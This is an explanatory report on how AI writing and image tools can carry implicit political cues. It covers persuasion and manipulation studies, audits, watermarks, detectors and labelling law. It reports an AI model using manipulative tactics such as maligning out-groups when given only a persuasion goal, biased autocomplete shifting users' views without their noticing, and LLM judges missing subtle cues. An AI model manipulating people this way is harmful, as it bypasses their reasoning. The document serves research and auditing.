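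In a direct test, researchers would have an AI system write or illustrate political messages, then identify the implicit cues in them and measure their effect on an audience. None of the studies described here does this, but two experiments on gender come fairly close. In one, described by the UChicago Data Science Institute, people used an AI writing assistant while evaluating "John" and "Jennifer". They offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John when the assistant's suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, a stereotypically female trait. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed analytical skill and confidence.

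In the other, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions that reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. People then chose traits for men and women, and their choices shifted toward the descriptions they had read. AI-written text can therefore strengthen or weaken a stereotype's influence on someone's judgment. Neither experiment involved a campaign message or a vote.

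### Influence that writers don't notice

The best evidence that AI can sway people without their noticing comes from autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

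Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help.

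People who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. That comparison is less reliable than the one between randomly assigned groups, because these people selected themselves.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person changed. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's stayed the same. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions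 "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Warning people about its bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

These participants missed two things that an awareness check can ask about, the slant of the suggestions and the effect on themselves. But the suggestions stated their positions openly. For example, when a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant proposed that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants overlooked the bias across a series of such sentences, whereas a person who misses an implicit cue overlooks what a single sentence or picture suggests about a group. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured a change in opinion, not priming.

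The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether voters would miss an AI-written group cue. They are more relevant to the staffer who drafts the message. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that writers who see AI suggestions shift from coming up with ideas themselves to evaluating and building on the AI's. If one of those suggestions contains a phrase such as "inner-city", a staffer may judge it reasonable and keep it without meaning to evoke race. This extension of the findings is plausible, but nobody in these experiments was writing for a campaign.

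### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

The persuasion experiments don't separate fair arguments from manipulative ones. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do so with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or actions then change (efficacy).

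Their nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In a policy study, the procedure was as follows:

1. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. The control group read one-sided arguments on flip cards. The others discussed the policy with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. With "explicit steering", its instructions told it to use specific manipulative cues. With "non-explicit steering", it had the goal but no such instruction, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
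3. Participants rated the policy again. They could then sign a petition and give up part of their bonus payment as a donation. The organisations were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.
4. Another language model, the "judge", read the model's responses and marked any manipulative cues.

Akbulut and colleagues use "cue" to mean any of eight manipulative tactics, which they selected with advice from outside experts. This differs from its meaning in "implicit cue". The table paraphrases their definitions, and the examples are invented.

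| Tactic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | "Sign this and your rent will fall by spring." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a quick decision by stressing a deadline or shortage | "You have to decide tonight." |
| Appeals to guilt | Making someone feel they are doing harm | "If you stay at home, the next victim is your fault." |
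| Appeals to fear | Exaggerating or inventing a danger | "Nobody on your street will be safe." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in other people or institutions | "The news will never tell you the truth." |
| Doubt in perception | Undermining trust in one's own memory or judgment | "You're remembering that wrongly." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group negative traits, or blaming it unfairly | "Those people ruined this town." |
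| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | "All your neighbours have signed." |

The judge's reliability depended on how clear the case was. Akbulut and colleagues first tested it on clear positive and negative examples labelled by two to five outside experts, and it was right 94.8 percent of the time. They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out obvious negatives. On this set, the judge agreed with human labels only 57.3 percent of the time. People also disagreed about such cases. When experts labelled a small sample, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with non-expert labellers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So for borderline cases, there was hardly a settled right answer to check the judge against.

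In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained at least one of the eight tactics with explicit steering, compared with 8.8 percent without it. False alarms probably account for only a small part of the lower figure, because the judge found tactics in only 1.9 percent of responses in simulated conversations where the model helped a user to decide. The 8.8 percent is the more worrying result for an ordinary campaign, since it shows that the model sometimes used manipulative tactics when given only a goal.

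More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. The model used the tactics over three times as often with explicit steering as without it. Yet among participants who began on the other side of a policy question, about 49 percent switched to the model's side with explicit steering and 46 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the flip cards, 31 percent switched. On other topics, explicit steering sometimes helped. More people changed sides on health supplements, and more people strengthened an investment preference they already had. However, Akbulut and colleagues ran the judge only on the policy conversations, so they can't relate those gains to how often the tactics appeared.

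People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned an out-group. These correlations are weak evidence, since the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. A model may also turn to fear because a participant is already resisting. Still, maligning an out-group is the tactic closest to a group cue, and its correlation with more persuasion makes it a good candidate for a proper experiment.

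### How a test for overt tactics can miss a cue

A simple way to check whether a test can detect an implicit cue is to give it two versions of a message, one with the cue and one without. The two invented lines from earlier, "Violent criminals are getting out early" and "Violent inner-city criminals are getting out early", differ only in the word "inner-city". A judge using the eight definitions might mark both as appeals to fear, or neither. If it scores the two lines the same, it has failed to detect the cue.

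"Othering and maligning" is the only category that could separate the pair. To apply it, the judge would have to infer that "inner-city" refers to Black people. The definition doesn't rule that out, but the judge did little better than chance on borderline cases of this kind. The other seven categories mostly describe open pressure on the listener, such as a deadline or an accusation. The judge also received only text, so it could not have detected a darkened beard or a mug shot. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also say that they tested the model as the manipulator in a conversation, not as a tool for making manipulative content, which is how a campaign would use it to produce leaflets.

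*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of tactics, but it also leaves out coded words and stereotypes about groups. It scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies, including fabrication, false authority, flattery and emotional blackmail, in 1,000 scenarios, some of them about controversial social issues. A language model played the user in every conversation, which can distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative tactics rose from 8.8 to 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering.

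*CogManip* does have one feature worth borrowing, a judge that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. If a model drafting a leaflet wrote in its reasoning that a certain neighbourhood's name would alarm white homeowners, this would be much better evidence that the cue was deliberate than the leaflet alone. The absence of such a note would prove little, because a model can reproduce an association from its training data without mentioning it in its reasoning.

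### Auditing by comparison

A single output may look innocent, so an audit for implicit cues should compare many. An auditor could begin by swapping one detail in otherwise identical requests. For example, they might ask for a leaflet attacking an invented candidate's record on crime, naming him Owen Ryan in 200 requests and Omar Rahman in another 200. Reviewers then read the leaflets with the name covered and mark words such as "dangerous" or "outsider", along with any unflattering pictures. If these appear much more often for Rahman, the name must have caused the difference. Real candidates would be less useful because their records also differ. The auditor should also count refusals, because a system that attacks one man but declines to attack the other has treated them differently.

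Researchers have already used simpler comparisons of this kind. Aldahoul and colleagues cite work in which researchers asked language models for limericks about politicians from different parties and compared their tone. They also cite studies that found that models linked speakers of African American English with negative traits, and Muslims with violence. At least some models therefore contain the associations that an implicit cue relies on, although limericks are very different from campaign leaflets.

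The auditor could next keep the candidate the same and change the intended audience. This could reveal a cue that works on only part of an audience, as a dog whistle does. A system might write about "working families" for one group of voters and "inner-city families" for another, a change of wording that mattered in White's food stamp experiment. Personalisation added little on average in the experiments above, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but these results don't rule out such a cue.

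Pictures call for a tally of who appears in which role. Suppose an auditor asks an image generator for 1,200 leaflet pictures about crime, each showing one person as an offender, a victim or a police officer. Half of the requests name no audience. The other half are the same except that they say the leaflet is for "older suburban homeowners". Reviewers who don't know which request produced which picture record whether the person has dark skin. With invented results, the tally might look like this:

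| Role | Dark-skinned, no audience named | Dark-skinned, for suburban homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | 62 of 200 (31%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Victim | 58 of 200 (29%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Police officer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |
| All roles | 180 of 600 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

Naming the audience raised the share of offenders who were dark-skinned by 17 percentage points and roughly halved the share of victims who were. Counting faces without regard to role would miss this change, because 30 percent of the people in both sets are dark-skinned. With 200 pictures per cell, the margin of error on the 17-point increase is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 pictures per cell, the margin would be about 19 points, and chance could not be ruled out. A test with only a few images is therefore not enough to clear a system.

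An auditor who compares the two columns doesn't have to decide what share of offenders should be dark-skinned, which could depend on population figures, arrest records or the wish to avoid a stereotype. But the comparison would miss a bias that appears whatever the audience. If 48 percent of the offenders and 15 percent of the victims the generator drew were dark-skinned in both columns, swapping the audience would show no difference, and only comparing offenders with victims would reveal the pattern.

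The audit should use the system as the campaign has set it up, including its standing instructions. Instructions alone more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics in Gemini 3 Pro. Updates can also change how persuasive a system is. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o from different dates moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Results from one country may not apply in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and coded phrases are probably even less likely than arguments to work the same way across countries.

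### Choosing the best of many variants

A system could pass this audit and still help to produce messages with implicit cues, because the campaign also decides which drafts to use. With AI, a campaign can easily generate 100 versions of a leaflet, show each to a sample of voters and print the most successful one. The versions will differ in small, accidental ways, such as the phrase "inner-city" or a darker photograph. If such a detail wins votes, the campaign will tend to choose a version that contains it, even if nobody has noticed the detail.

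Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar effect on accuracy. In some of their 2025 experiments, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had selected only for persuasiveness. The gain in persuasion was smaller with commercial models, perhaps because their replies were more alike and left less to choose from.

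How much a campaign gains by picking a winner depends on how different the variants really are and how precisely it can measure them. Suppose the true effects of 100 variants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The outcome is whether a viewer supports the candidate, and support is near 50 percent. With *n* viewers per variant, the standard error of each result, in percentage points, is

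s = 100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Part of the winner's lead is luck, and the expected true lead over the average variant is

2.5 × 0.5² / √(0.5² + s²)

| | 1,000 viewers per variant | 50,000 viewers per variant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each result | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Winner's apparent lead | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |
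| Winner's true lead | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |

If a campaign tests 100 drafts on 1,000 viewers each, the winning draft seems to be 4.2 points better than average, but nearly all of that is luck. With 50,000 viewers per draft, or five million in total, the campaign gets most of the 1.25 points it would gain with perfect measurement. A small campaign that tests 100 drafts will therefore gain little and probably overestimate its gain. A very large one could gain about a point, which is enough to decide a close election if the effect lasts until people vote.

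The same arithmetic shows how selection could favour a cue. Suppose that 10 of the 100 variants contain an implicit cue that adds 1 point to their effect, and that the other differences between variants are small enough to keep the overall standard deviation at 0.5. A variant picked at random would contain the cue 10 percent of the time. The winning variant would contain it about 32 percent of the time with 1,000 viewers per variant, and about 96 percent of the time with 50,000. More careful testing is more likely to select the cue because it identifies the most effective variants more reliably.

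A cue whose gains and losses cancelled out across the test audience would have no advantage in such a contest. It could have an advantage if a separate contest were run for each segment of the electorate, since some segments will lean towards resentment even if the electorate as a whole doesn't.

An auditor who saw only the winning leaflet could not tell whether the AI system often produces the cue or rarely does and the campaign's testing selected a draft that contained it. The rejected drafts would help the auditor distinguish the two. If a coded phrase appears in a tenth of all drafts but in half of the winners over many contests, the selection process is favouring it, even if the staff never discussed the phrase.

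## Checking whether and how a piece was edited

Outsiders usually have only a campaign's published file, not its rejected drafts, and most first want to know whether someone edited the file and whether AI was involved. They can read the file's signed edit history, look for a watermark, run a detector or rely on the sender to disclose the edit. None of these methods tests for implicit cues. At best they identify an altered picture, or the altered part of one, and a person still has to work out what the change conveys.

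### Edit histories and watermarks

Software that supports the C2PA standard keeps a list of edits, such as a crop or a colour adjustment. It attaches this list to the file along with a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the record fails verification. The failure shows that something changed after the last signature, but it doesn't show what changed.

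These records are metadata, which can disappear or change as files move between platforms, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. A missing record isn't evidence of dishonesty, because many honest photographs lack one too. Coverage is improving, and Google's Pixel 10 phones already record edits to photos and any use of generative AI. But in January 2026 Jeremy Carrasco, who specialises in debunking AI videos, didn't expect the C2PA system to be widely adopted for at least another year (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). Even a complete record may not show whether an edit darkened a beard or made a routine correction.

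A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID marks AI-generated or AI-edited images with a signal that people can't see but Google's software can detect. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the watermark exposed a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell even after people had screenshotted it and shared it across several platforms.

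SynthID only covers AI tools whose makers have adopted it. OpenAI joined in May 2026, but Anthropic does not take part. Google's chatbot Gemini can check for the watermark, but Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says it recognises only content made with Google's own tools, so a picture from ChatGPT needs OpenAI's checker. In a small test for eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's model. OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, so the watermark may not survive in other pictures as it did in the McConnell case.

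A negative result therefore doesn't rule out AI, let alone editing by hand. A positive result is much stronger evidence that AI was involved, but it doesn't show what the AI did, since removing a scratch and reshaping a face could both produce a positive result.

People can also get a wrong answer from a working watermark. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a fault in how Gemini reported SynthID results. Schenk uploaded an AI-generated picture and a real photograph to the same chat and asked about each. Gemini reported the same result for the second file as for the first, whichever came first, and it did the same with videos. A real photograph could therefore be reported as AI-made because someone had checked a fake before it. Schenk suspected that the chatbot was mixing up the detector's results. Google told him on 16 July 2026 that it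 had fixed the problem, and his own tests supported this.

### Detectors, area and meaning

AI-image detectors are models trained to find patterns that image generators leave in a picture, and they need neither a record nor a watermark. To help with implicit cues, they need to find small edits that change a picture's meaning. *Semi-Truths* (Pal, Kruk and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset that can partly test this ability, with about 27,600 real images and 1.33 million AI-altered versions of them.

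Two methods produced the altered images. In the first, a language model proposed a replacement for a marked part of an image, such as a cat for a dog, and an image generator redrew that part. In the second, the language model rewrote a caption for the whole image, and the generator changed the image to match. Each altered image comes with measurements of how much of its area changed and how much its meaning changed.

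The language model worked from definitions of three sizes of change in meaning:

- A small change doesn't significantly alter the overall meaning. Examples include changing the colour of an object or slightly adjusting the colours of the picture.
- A medium change slightly alters how viewers see the subject. Examples include moving a person within the frame or changing someone's emotions.
- A large change transforms the message, for instance by altering the main subject or adding a major element to the background.

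These definitions work for holiday photographs but fit political ones poorly. Darkening someone's skin would probably count as a small change because it changes only colour, and adding tears to a calm face as a medium one. The definitions also ignore the caption and the associations viewers bring to the picture.

Pal and colleagues tested six openly available detectors on 27,000 real and 60,000 altered images. Three labelled almost everything real, so they caught practically none of the altered images. The table shows the other three. For area, "small" means the quarter of edits that covered the least of the image, and "large" means the quarter that covered the most.

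| Detector | Altered images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Caught, small to large area | Caught, small to large change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalFakeDetect | 87% | 66% | 87% to 91% | 86% to 88% |
| DE-FAKE | 71% | 48% | 70% to 71% | 72% to 71% |
| CrossEfficientViT | 30% | 37% | 29% to 26% | 30% to 31% |

The area of an edit and its effect on meaning made little difference to detection. Area mattered more for two of the three detectors, but only by 3 or 4 percentage points. When change was measured by how similar the two pictures look, UniversalFakeDetect caught 88 percent of the larger changes and 93 percent of the smaller ones. On this evidence, detectors don't miss an edit just because it is small. But a detector's flag doesn't show whether the edit matters.

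The false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer runs UniversalFakeDetect on 1,000 campaign photographs, 100 of which AI has altered. It would flag 87 of those and about 593 of the 900 real ones. Only 13 percent of the roughly 680 flagged photographs would be altered, barely more than the 10 percent expected from a random selection. CrossEfficientViT would do worse, because it flagged real images more often than altered ones.

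The kind of edit affected detection much more than its size. When the generator added subtle freckles to skin, DE-FAKE detected 63 percent of the 127 images and CrossEfficientViT detected 7 percent. When it replaced an ear with an earring, CrossEfficientViT detected 7 percent and UniversalFakeDetect detected 97 percent. Pal and colleagues' results for individual edits don't include darker skin. Because detection rates vary this widely, a detector that does well on earrings may not do well on skin tone.

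Pal and colleagues also asked people to compare originals with altered versions and rate the change as "not much", "some" or "a lot". The ratings correlated moderately with the area of the edit (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match) and weakly or not at all with the other measures. This suggests that the automatic measures of meaning are a weak substitute for human judgment. It isn't evidence that viewers overlook changes in meaning, because they were asked only how much had changed.

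These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and image generators have changed a lot since. A current commercial detector may do much better. One such detector correctly judged the photograph described next, but a single pair of pictures is a weak test.

### The White House photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

In January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Black civil rights lawyer, over a protest inside a church in St Paul, Minnesota. On the morning of 22 January, Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest, in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. About half an hour later, the White House posted what seemed to be the same photograph, except that she was sobbing. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reports that the text on the picture called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

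The post did not disclose the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, and had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon. Users of X, where it appeared, later added a note describing the picture as "digitally altered". When journalists asked about it, the White House referred them to a post in which a spokesman wrote, "The memes will continue."

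Anyone who compares the two pictures can see the tears, but the evidence that Levy Armstrong's skin was also darkened is weaker. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that her skin also appears darker. The digital rights group EFF treats the darkening as a fact, and in International Business Times UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, Levy Armstrong says, "They darkened my skin". However, CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* describes the two pictures as apparently the same apart from her expression. None of these reports gives a measurement of her skin tone in the two files.

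Journalists and researchers checked the White House picture in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| SynthID through Gemini, first attempt | Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it |
| SynthID through Gemini, second attempt | "An authentic photograph", with no mention of SynthID |
| SynthID through Gemini, third attempt | Not made with Google's AI, though possibly with another company's |
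| Resemble.AI, a commercial detector | Signs of manipulation in the White House version; Noem's version real |
| Overlay of the two pictures by Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher | Manipulated |

Gemini gave the three answers on the same day and, as far as The Intercept could tell, about the same file. The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer and later revised the article and its headline. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), Google couldn't reproduce the first result and never explained the discrepancy. The public had no other way to check for the watermark, so it is unclear whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a false negative.

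In its first answer, Gemini reported that technical markers showed the use of Google's AI "to alter the subject's appearance". A watermark can show that Google's AI was used on a picture, but not that it changed someone's appearance. Gemini probably inferred the change by comparing the pictures, since The Intercept had uploaded Noem's version in the same request. An answer that looks like a forensic result may therefore combine a detector's output with a chatbot's guess.

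After all these checks, nobody had established whether AI was involved, though Farid thought it likely. EFF reports that the New York Times got nearly identical pictures by asking Gemini and Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter Noem's photograph. AI could easily have made the picture, but an experienced editor could also have painted the tears by hand. The manipulation itself was never in serious doubt, because Noem had posted the original. EFF points out that without it the public might never have learned what the arrest really looked like. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, but most people in campaign photographs won't have one.

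Suppose the White House had truthfully labeled the picture "edited with AI". The label would have been a useful warning to be careful, but viewers could not have learned from it that Levy Armstrong wasn't crying. They could reasonably have assumed that AI had sharpened the picture or blurred the agent's face. The label also would not have described any change to her skin tone, or what a darker face might suggest beside the words "agitator" and "riots". The same picture would not have qualified for the label if the White House had made it with ordinary editing software.

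The two changes would need different corrections. The tears misrepresent what happened, so a fact-checker can reply that she was calm, but the darker skin can't easily be rebutted in a sentence. The most useful disclosure would have shown the original photograph next to the altered one and described both changes.

### What triggers a label in law

The European Union's rules are unusually detailed. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It creates two duties for pictures. Companies that provide AI systems must put a detectable, machine-readable mark in their systems' output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must add a label that people can see or hear. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, and that fines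 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing and AI that doesn't substantially alter the material or its meaning. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on what these exceptions cover. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Minor cropping, colour correction, lightening and darkening are exempt. An edit requires a mark if it changes the colour of a person's skin, substantially changes a face, or darkens a picture so much that its message changes.

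Under this test, a tiny edit can require a mark and a large one can be exempt. A provider may have to consider what an edit means when deciding whether to mark it, but the mark doesn't convey that meaning to the viewer. The guidelines call only for people to be able to find out that AI generated or manipulated the content, and they do not require providers to record the history of the changes.

The limits are also hard to apply to skin tone. Using AI to darken an entire photograph a little probably falls under the exemption for minor darkening, even though the faces get darker too, but darkening only one face by the same amount changes a person's skin colour. Colouring a black-and-white photograph is also exempt, although the software has to choose a skin colour for everyone in it. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines had treated such colouring as a substantial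 change only months earlier.

The test for a visible label is different. The guidelines define a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The people need not be real, so a lifelike picture of an invented shoplifter can qualify. The sender need not intend to deceive, which helps with implicit cues because it avoids the dispute over motive that followed the flier with Mamdani's darkened beard. But colour correction and cosmetic changes may be too minor to count, depending on how they affect viewers' belief that the picture is authentic.

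The next table applies the guidelines to invented cases. The answers are interpretations of the text, and a regulator or court could disagree with the less certain ones.

| What someone does | Machine-readable mark? | Visible deep-fake label? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI to darken a whole photograph slightly | No | Probably not |
| Uses AI to darken one person's skin | Yes | Depends on the context |
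| Uses AI to add tears to a real person's face | Yes | Yes |
| Uses AI to generate a realistic shoplifter | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts the single word "inner-city" from an AI assistant | No | No |
| Has AI pick a genuine mug shot from an archive | No | No |
| Darkens one person's skin by hand, without AI | No | No |

The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, presumably because marking each one would be absurd. The "inner-city" case falls under this exemption. The guidelines also exempt systems that only select or rank existing material, which covers the mug shot. Both exemptions are reasonable for a law about synthetic content, but together they cover two of the simplest ways to add an implicit cue.

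Longer text often doesn't need a visible label either. The duty to label applies to AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A party would probably meet both conditions if it had a staffer check an AI-drafted leaflet and then published it under its own name. But the staffer might find a slanted draft reasonable, as some writers in the autocomplete experiments did with slanted suggestions.

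Calling a picture a meme, as the White House did, would not exempt a European campaign from disclosing a deep fake. Deep fakes in evidently satirical or creative works still need a disclosure, though a less intrusive one, and the satire has to be evident to the people who see it. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant whom Huamani quotes, said that people who are constantly online would recognise the Levy Armstrong picture as a meme, while "your grandparents" might not. Under the guidelines, a picture can count as a deep fake if it misleads a foreseeable part of the audience, such as older people.

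Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June 2026. The code generally calls for providers to combine several kinds of machine-readable marking, which would help when one kind is lost. According to the law firm Philip Lee, it also calls for people who publish deep fakes to use a common EU icon. A shared icon should be easier to recognise than a different label on every platform, but it gives no more information about what changed.

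American state laws have different triggers. New York's depends on whether political media are materially deceptive, while the California AI Transparency Act of 2024 includes requirements for clear and conspicuous disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio, as Wittenberg and colleagues note. New York's test can miss a cue made entirely of true parts, and California's disclosure requirements will miss anything people make without AI.

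### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Labelling every use of AI avoids these judgments about meaning, but Meta found that it causes other problems. In May 2024 the company began labelling synthetic content "Made with AI" across its platforms. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had made it. A photographer who had removed a speck of dust, for example, could seem to have generated the whole picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content either made or edited with AI tools.

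The new wording is more accurate because it no longer implies that AI made the whole picture. But it could equally refer to the missing speck or to an invented face, so it doesn't help someone looking for implicit cues tell which kind of edit was made.

Other companies' experience suggests that Meta's difficulty is common. *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, collects lessons from several technology and media organisations. One organisation reported that most AI edits on a social media platform were cosmetic or artistic and didn't substantially change what the content meant. If that holds more widely, labelling every AI edit will mostly mark harmless ones. Some platforms still preferred too many labels to too few, partly because they were worried about elections.

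According to the same collection, one platform found that many creators didn't know they had used AI, presumably because ordinary editing software now includes it. Self-disclosure will therefore miss some edits by honest people. It will also miss edits by people who choose not to disclose them, and a campaign that has darkened an opponent's face has an obvious reason not to. Self-disclosure works best for content like the Cuomo campaign's video, where the use of AI was never going to be a secret.

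Partnership on AI recommends that disclosures reveal how someone materially altered the content. It contrasts sharpening the stars in a picture of space with showing an astronaut on the moon without a helmet, which could lead people to think that humans can breathe there. The distinction works well when an edit creates a false belief about the physical world, but it is harder to apply to an edit that darkens a beard, where the two sides may disagree about whether the change conveys anything.

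### How labels affect audiences

Even a well-designed label is of little use if people respond to the message as they would without it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels change people's responses in a study of 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and showed the third no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

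The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label could therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed that AI had written the message, so missing or doubting the label doesn't explain the result. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The exception was older participants, whose support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

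Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm views, and they asked GPT-4o for arguments based on evidence and expert opinion. They suggest that labels may do especially little to weaken such arguments, because a good reason is equally good whoever writes it. The word "expert" in the AI label may also have reassured people. The result is good evidence that a bare AI label won't weaken a reasoned argument, but much weaker evidence about a label's effect on a vivid picture or an attack on a candidate.

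In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an "AI-generated" label did lower belief in misleading posts. This is probably because the pictures in those posts served as evidence that something had happened, and learning that AI made a picture is a good reason to doubt the event. An argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it in the same way.

The same experiments show that labels can affect belief and behaviour differently. In both, the "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, all three labels that didn't mention AI ("artificial", "manipulated" and "false") made people less willing to share. So naming the technology looks like one of the weaker ways to slow the spread of a misleading picture. However, the experiments measured stated intentions about a single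 post. Some participants also admitted that they hadn't noticed the label at first, and even more people would miss it in a busy feed.

The second experiment also tested a label that combined the two approaches, stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. This label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest reduction of any label in that experiment. The combined effect was no greater than the sum of the two parts' separate effects. Such a label would suit the added tears better than it would suit an implicit cue.

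Neither study measured priming, so neither shows whether a label weakens an implicit cue. A label may not, because a viewer can accept that AI altered a face and still associate that face more strongly with crime. The association doesn't depend on the picture being genuine. A label might also put people on their guard by drawing attention to the altered part. Mendelberg's theory would predict this if the label made them recognise the racial content, but "edited with AI" gives them no particular reason to think about race.

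Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled content. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that viewers may take an unlabelled picture for a verified one. They didn't test this, and other research has found mixed evidence. If it does happen, a labelling system would give some extra credibility to the cues that current triggers leave out, including the hand-darkened face and the genuine mug shot.

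## Reading text for coded words and insinuation

A person or software has to read the text to find a single coded word such as "inner-city", because neither marks nor labels will reveal it. The software has improved quickly, but researchers have mostly tested it on social media and extremist forums, where the writing is far cruder than in a campaign leaflet.

### One expression, two audiences

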